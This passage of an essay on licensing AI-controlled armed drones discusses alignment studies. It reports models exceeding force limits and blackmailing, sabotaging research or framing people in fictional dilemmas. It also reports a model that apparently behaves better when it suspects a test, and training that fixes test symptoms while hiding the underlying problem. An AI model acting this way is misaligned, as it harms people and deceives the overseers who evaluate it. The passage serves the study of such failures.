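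Questioning a model is therefore a poor way to decide whether to license an armed machine. A vendor's model that explains perfectly why nobody should spray a deaf man might still spray one on the job. Testers need to give it the whole job and watch what it does. The 3 runs out of 25 also weaken the case for relying only on a force limit written into a model's instructions. A separate program that blocks the spray works even when the model has reasoned that it can exceed the limit.

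A model that behaves well in a test it recognizes may not behave as well on patrol. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in the experiment that didn't attack, but it also seemed to reason more often that someone might be testing its behavior. Police trainers face a similar problem when an officer knows that the man with the rubber knife is an instructor.

### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

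Better training might close the gap between what a model says and what it does. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report experiments at Anthropic on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They put it in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did something of the kind 22 percent of the time. Then they tried several kinds of extra training:

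| Extra training | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | About 1% or less |

Correct examples alone helped surprisingly little. Most of the benefit came from examples that gave good reasons. The advice conversations worked with only a small fraction of the training text. Without the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, misconduct went back up to 19 percent.

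This is some of the best evidence for teaching machines judgment, because the advice conversations were nothing like the test. In them, the model only advised a user who faced a dilemma, yet the training changed what the model did when it had to act itself. The Chicago police course was loosely similar, since it also taught interpretation rather than particular actions.

A related experiment suggests that examples alone can't settle a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before giving them the usual training in good behavior. Two models given different principles had different values even after identical behavioral training. Two cities that trained their drones on the same thousand recordings might therefore still get drones that treat an unfamiliar case differently.

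Some of Anthropic's training carried over less well than the advice conversations did. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like those in the test cut misconduct in the test, but not in separate audits of the model's behavior. They consider such training risky because it is likely to fix the symptom without fixing the underlying problem, and makes that problem harder to detect.

They traced the model's original misconduct mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect something similar about Mythos 5, whose good values may shape its answers more than its work on long tasks. They couldn't check this without knowing more about how Anthropic trained it.

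Controlling an armed drone would be even further from the model's training. Anthropic found that adding descriptions of tools to its training conversations, even tools the model did not need, substantially reduced misconduct in tasks with tools. Nobody has shown that values learned from text extend to a machine with a camera and pepper spray, and the mixed results with software tasks do not justify assuming that they do.

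The failure in the separate audits also complicates Davis's advice to publish sample cases with their answers. A vendor could train its model on all two hundred of a city's published cases and pass every one without improving how its drone behaves in other situations. The city would also need to test the model on another two hundred cases that it had kept secret.
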